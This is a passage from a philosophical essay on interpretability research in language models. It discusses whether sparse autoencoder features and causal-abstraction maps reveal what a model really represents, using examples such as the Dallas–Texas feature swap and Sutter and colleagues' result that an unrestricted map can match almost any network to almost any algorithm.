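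A part that divides into smaller parts can still be the model's own. A wall is made of bricks and also of molecules, and both are real. Likewise, a model could use an internal state that represents Texas even if that state is a combination of simpler ones. Differences between seeds are a more serious problem, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can divide the same activation into two sets of parts, neither of which subdivides the other.

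The most reassuring evidence from the Dallas experiment is that the swap from "Texas" to "California" worked, so those features corresponded to something the model used, whatever a second run might have found. The Jacobian lens, which doesn't rely on a learned dictionary, also found unmentioned steps such as "spider". Since two methods with such different assumptions both find intermediate steps of this kind, the steps are less likely to be artifacts of the methods.

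### What the autoencoder assumes about context

An autoencoder treats each token's activation separately, because its error and penalty are sums over tokens. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that the features active at one token are independent of those active at earlier tokens, and that the number of features needed to describe an activation doesn't depend on its position in the text.

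Neither assumption fits the activations they measured. In the models they studied, the activations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variation in the current token's activations. Activations also became more complex as a text went on, which makes sense if a model accumulates information from the text.

They built an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which divides each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. A small attention layer computes the predictable part from earlier activations. The novel part is the remainder, and only it has to be sparse. On web text, the new method accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in Gemma-2-2B's activations, compared with 78 and 79 per cent for two standard autoencoders. So researchers can't choose between these ways of dividing an activation by how well each one reconstructs it.

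The difference showed up when the researchers tried to change what the model predicted. They arranged nine familiar words, such as "apple" and "car", as points in a network, then wrote out the words visited on a random walk through it. After enough steps, the model began to predict words linked to the current one. It can't have learned these links in training, because the researchers had made them up.

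In the predictable part, the words had the same arrangement as the points. Standard autoencoder features and the novel part showed this arrangement only partially. The researchers then moved the activation at the last word to another word's position in the arrangement. If the model used the arrangement, it should then predict that other word's neighbours. This worked for four of the nine words with the predictable part, and for none with the standard features or the novel part.

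Four out of nine isn't many, and the comparison comes from the people who designed the new method, on one small model. A more careful edit of standard features than theirs might also have done better. But the experiment is closer than most to what the combinatorial theory describes, because the model had to put familiar words into relations that nobody had ever given them, and standard features captured these relations badly.

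A counterfactual supposition such as "Suppose Dallas were in California" has to keep affecting how the model processes many later tokens. An autoencoder that treats every token separately seems poorly suited to finding a state that persists across tokens. If researchers searched such an autoencoder for a feature that marks a supposition and found nothing, the autoencoder could easily have missed a feature that the model has.

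### The strong feature hypothesis

Paulo and Belrose note that many researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model, which might let them check that the model will never lie. This hope depends on the strong feature hypothesis, the idea that a network does all its work with directions in activation space, each of which stands for one thing a person could understand. Good evidence supports the weaker claim that networks represent *some* things as directions. But no number of successful examples can show that the rest of the network works the same way, particularly when researchers publish the examples that worked.

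One reason for doubt is that a computation may need steps that aren't about anything in the text. A program that repeats an operation five times keeps a count, and someone who saw only its inputs and outputs might never guess what the count was for. The binding IDs that link a cup to its colour seem to be an example of this in language models.

Another reason comes from Daniel Dennett, who described a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". Knowing this helped when playing against the program, but no part of it represented a rule to this effect. The tendency came from many other rules working together. Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A model could have tacit knowledge of Texas if it gave the right answers about Dallas, Houston and Austin through many separate connections, without any state that represented Texas. The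 shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that Lindsey and colleagues found alongside the "Texas" features may be one such connection.

Explaining understanding through features also risks a regress. If a model understood what Texas is *by* activating a Texas feature, something else in the model would have to understand that feature, and so on. At some point, the explanation has to describe what the network does with its states instead of adding further states. Features therefore can't explain understanding by themselves. This is not an objection to features whose content depends on how the network uses them, as most theories of content already require.

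So the strong hypothesis is probably false, but the case for a Texas state only requires that one state of the right kind exists. Showing that a model does *not* represent something requires far more, because even a complete search of the directions wouldn't cover the whole model.

Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a single network may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats. Mallory assumes that networks do represent things, and distinguishes contents stored in the weights from those carried by activations, and directions from distances. Attention compares activations at different tokens, so the model can use how close they are. Suppose the activations for "Dallas" and "Austin" are close in some attention head's comparison. The head could use this to choose Austin from a list of cities in the prompt, and the closeness might then represent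 that the two cities are in the same state. An autoencoder that processes one token at a time would miss this closeness.

Mallory also distinguishes three formats. In a nominal format, the vehicles are arbitrary labels, like the numbers some systems assign to tokens. In an analogue format, similarities among the vehicles mirror a pattern among the things they represent. A structural format also requires the system to compute with those relations, which is close to Williams's condition that a system must exploit a correspondence.

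This would explain some of the disagreement between methods, since each may be good at finding a different kind of vehicle. But it could also let researchers credit a model with content too easily, because a researcher who finds no direction for Texas can then try distances, planes and weights. Mallory's requirement that computations use the relation limits this, but only if researchers have a sound way to establish what a network uses.

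### Matching any network to any algorithm

Geiger and colleagues defend the best-developed method for establishing whether the parts found by analysis are the model's own. Researchers match the variables of an algorithm to parts of the network and test the match by intervening. The difficulty is deciding how much freedom to allow in the map between the two.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm for the task it performs, if there are no limits on how the network's activations are mapped to the algorithm's variables. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that would produce it.

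Suppose a network has memorised which state capital goes with each city and never works out the state. A researcher who believes it does use the state can choose a map that splits the activation for Dallas into a "state" part, with the value Texas, and a remainder. To test this, she changes the state part to California and uses the map to turn the result back into an activation. But she could have chosen a map that produces any activation that makes the network answer "Sacramento", such as one almost identical to the activation for Oakland. The test would then succeed even though the network never used the state.

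Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They then trained maps of different complexity between the network and an algorithm with one inner variable, which records the order of the names. They counted how often changing the matching part of the network had the effect that the algorithm predicts. With the most complex maps, the score reached 100 per cent even for models with random weights, which can't do the task, so the algorithm must have come from the map.

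Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which can rotate the space of activations but not bend it. The restriction helped in the experiment. The largest Pythia model tested began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, and the scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model improved, while a complex map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout. But some linear maps also scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have been adding something the model lacked.

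The bigger difficulty is justifying the restriction to linear maps. Geiger and colleagues mention a small recurrent network that uses a vector's direction to store a symbol and its length to store the symbol's position in a sequence. No linear map can separate the two. They know of no such case in a pretrained large language model, but researchers mostly use linear methods and would be unlikely to notice one. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a linear restriction may miss things that the model really does, but the method is uninformative without one.

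Another proposal is to require that a match also hold for new cases. The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on others. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complex map on names that weren't in its training data, it did badly. Geiger and colleagues consider this requirement the most important. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but say that few of these matches explain anything and that a good one should predict how the network will handle untried inputs. They cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

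Generalisation seems to me the better answer, because a map that only memorises activations has no way to pass the test.

Testing on new cases isn't a complete answer, because someone has to decide how different the new cases must be. Sutter and colleagues found that their complex maps worked on new sentences as long as the names were familiar, so the maps would have passed an easy test that changed the sentences but kept familiar names.

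A third option is to use an independent theory of content to exclude strange matches. If we already knew which parts of the network represented something, we could ignore maps that divide the network differently. This can't work if a part gets its content from its role in the algorithm, because we would have to know the algorithm before we could use content to identify it. A theory based on what training rewarded would avoid this circularity, since a network's history doesn't depend on which map a researcher chooses.

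The problem affects the Dallas experiment less than these results might suggest. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps so that interventions would have the effects the algorithm predicted, but nobody trained the "Texas" and "California" features to produce "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features by hand and chose how strongly to activate them, which gave them some freedom, but much less than a map with millions of adjustable weights provides.

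### Content as a gloss

These problems may look different to someone who thinks that content was never in the network. The philosopher Frances Egan holds that a computational theory of the mind has two layers. The first, the theory proper, is an account of which mathematical function a mechanism computes and how. The second is a gloss that describes the mechanism's states as being *about* something, which connects the mathematics to the ability we want to explain. One of her examples is David Marr's theory of vision, in which an early stage of processing calculates how sharply the light changes across an image. We say it detects edges because that helps us understand how people see. In another setting, the same mechanism could compute the same function without having anything to do with edges.

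Dennett agrees in part. He held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having them, and that this doesn't require a separate inner state for each belief. But he also thought that the patterns behind such predictions are real, and that anyone who overlooked them would be missing something. He wrote in 1978, in a line Geiger and colleagues quote, that the content of a vehicle "is and must be a function of its function in the system". That sounds much closer to the opposing view, on which content is a fact about how a system's causes and effects are organised, so observers can discover it and don't have to supply it.

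Suppose one autoencoder produces a "Texas" feature, while another, which reconstructs the activations equally well, produces features for the South and for oil but none for Texas. If content is a causal fact, these results need reconciling. Both sets of features might describe the same region of activation space, or one set might have less effect on what the model does. If neither is true, at least one description of the model is wrong. On Egan's view, there may be nothing to reconcile, because both sets could be useful glosses on the same mathematics, one for explaining answers about capitals and the other for explaining answers about the economy.

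Not every interpretation is acceptable, though. Calling the pattern "Texas" would be useless if it were active mainly on recipes. Matching the random networks to the algorithm about names would be useless too, because the match doesn't help predict what those networks write.

The gloss view also makes absence much less puzzling. If people assign the content, a state can be about Texas, Atlantis or a Texas governed from Houston as easily as a pin on a map can stand for any of them. But then "the model represents Texas" doesn't further explain why the model answers "Austin". The activations and weights explain that, and we use the content only to identify which of our questions the explanation answers. Someone who rejects inner representations could agree with nearly all of this.

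The view that states have content only because someone interprets them would lead to an infinite regress if it also applied to people's thoughts, since each interpreter's thoughts would need interpreting in turn. A defender can limit the view to the inner states that computational theories describe, and leave open what makes a whole person's thoughts about something. This avoids the regress, but it doesn't explain the content of the interpreters' thoughts, which all the other content depends on.

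The causal view has trouble with a different question, whether the "Texas" pattern is about the place or the word. The existing swaps fit both readings. A defender of the causal view can say that there is an answer and that an experiment like the one Williams proposes with capitals could find it. On the gloss view, that experiment would still be worth doing, but it would only show which description predicts more of the model's behaviour, and people might reasonably keep using the other for some purposes.
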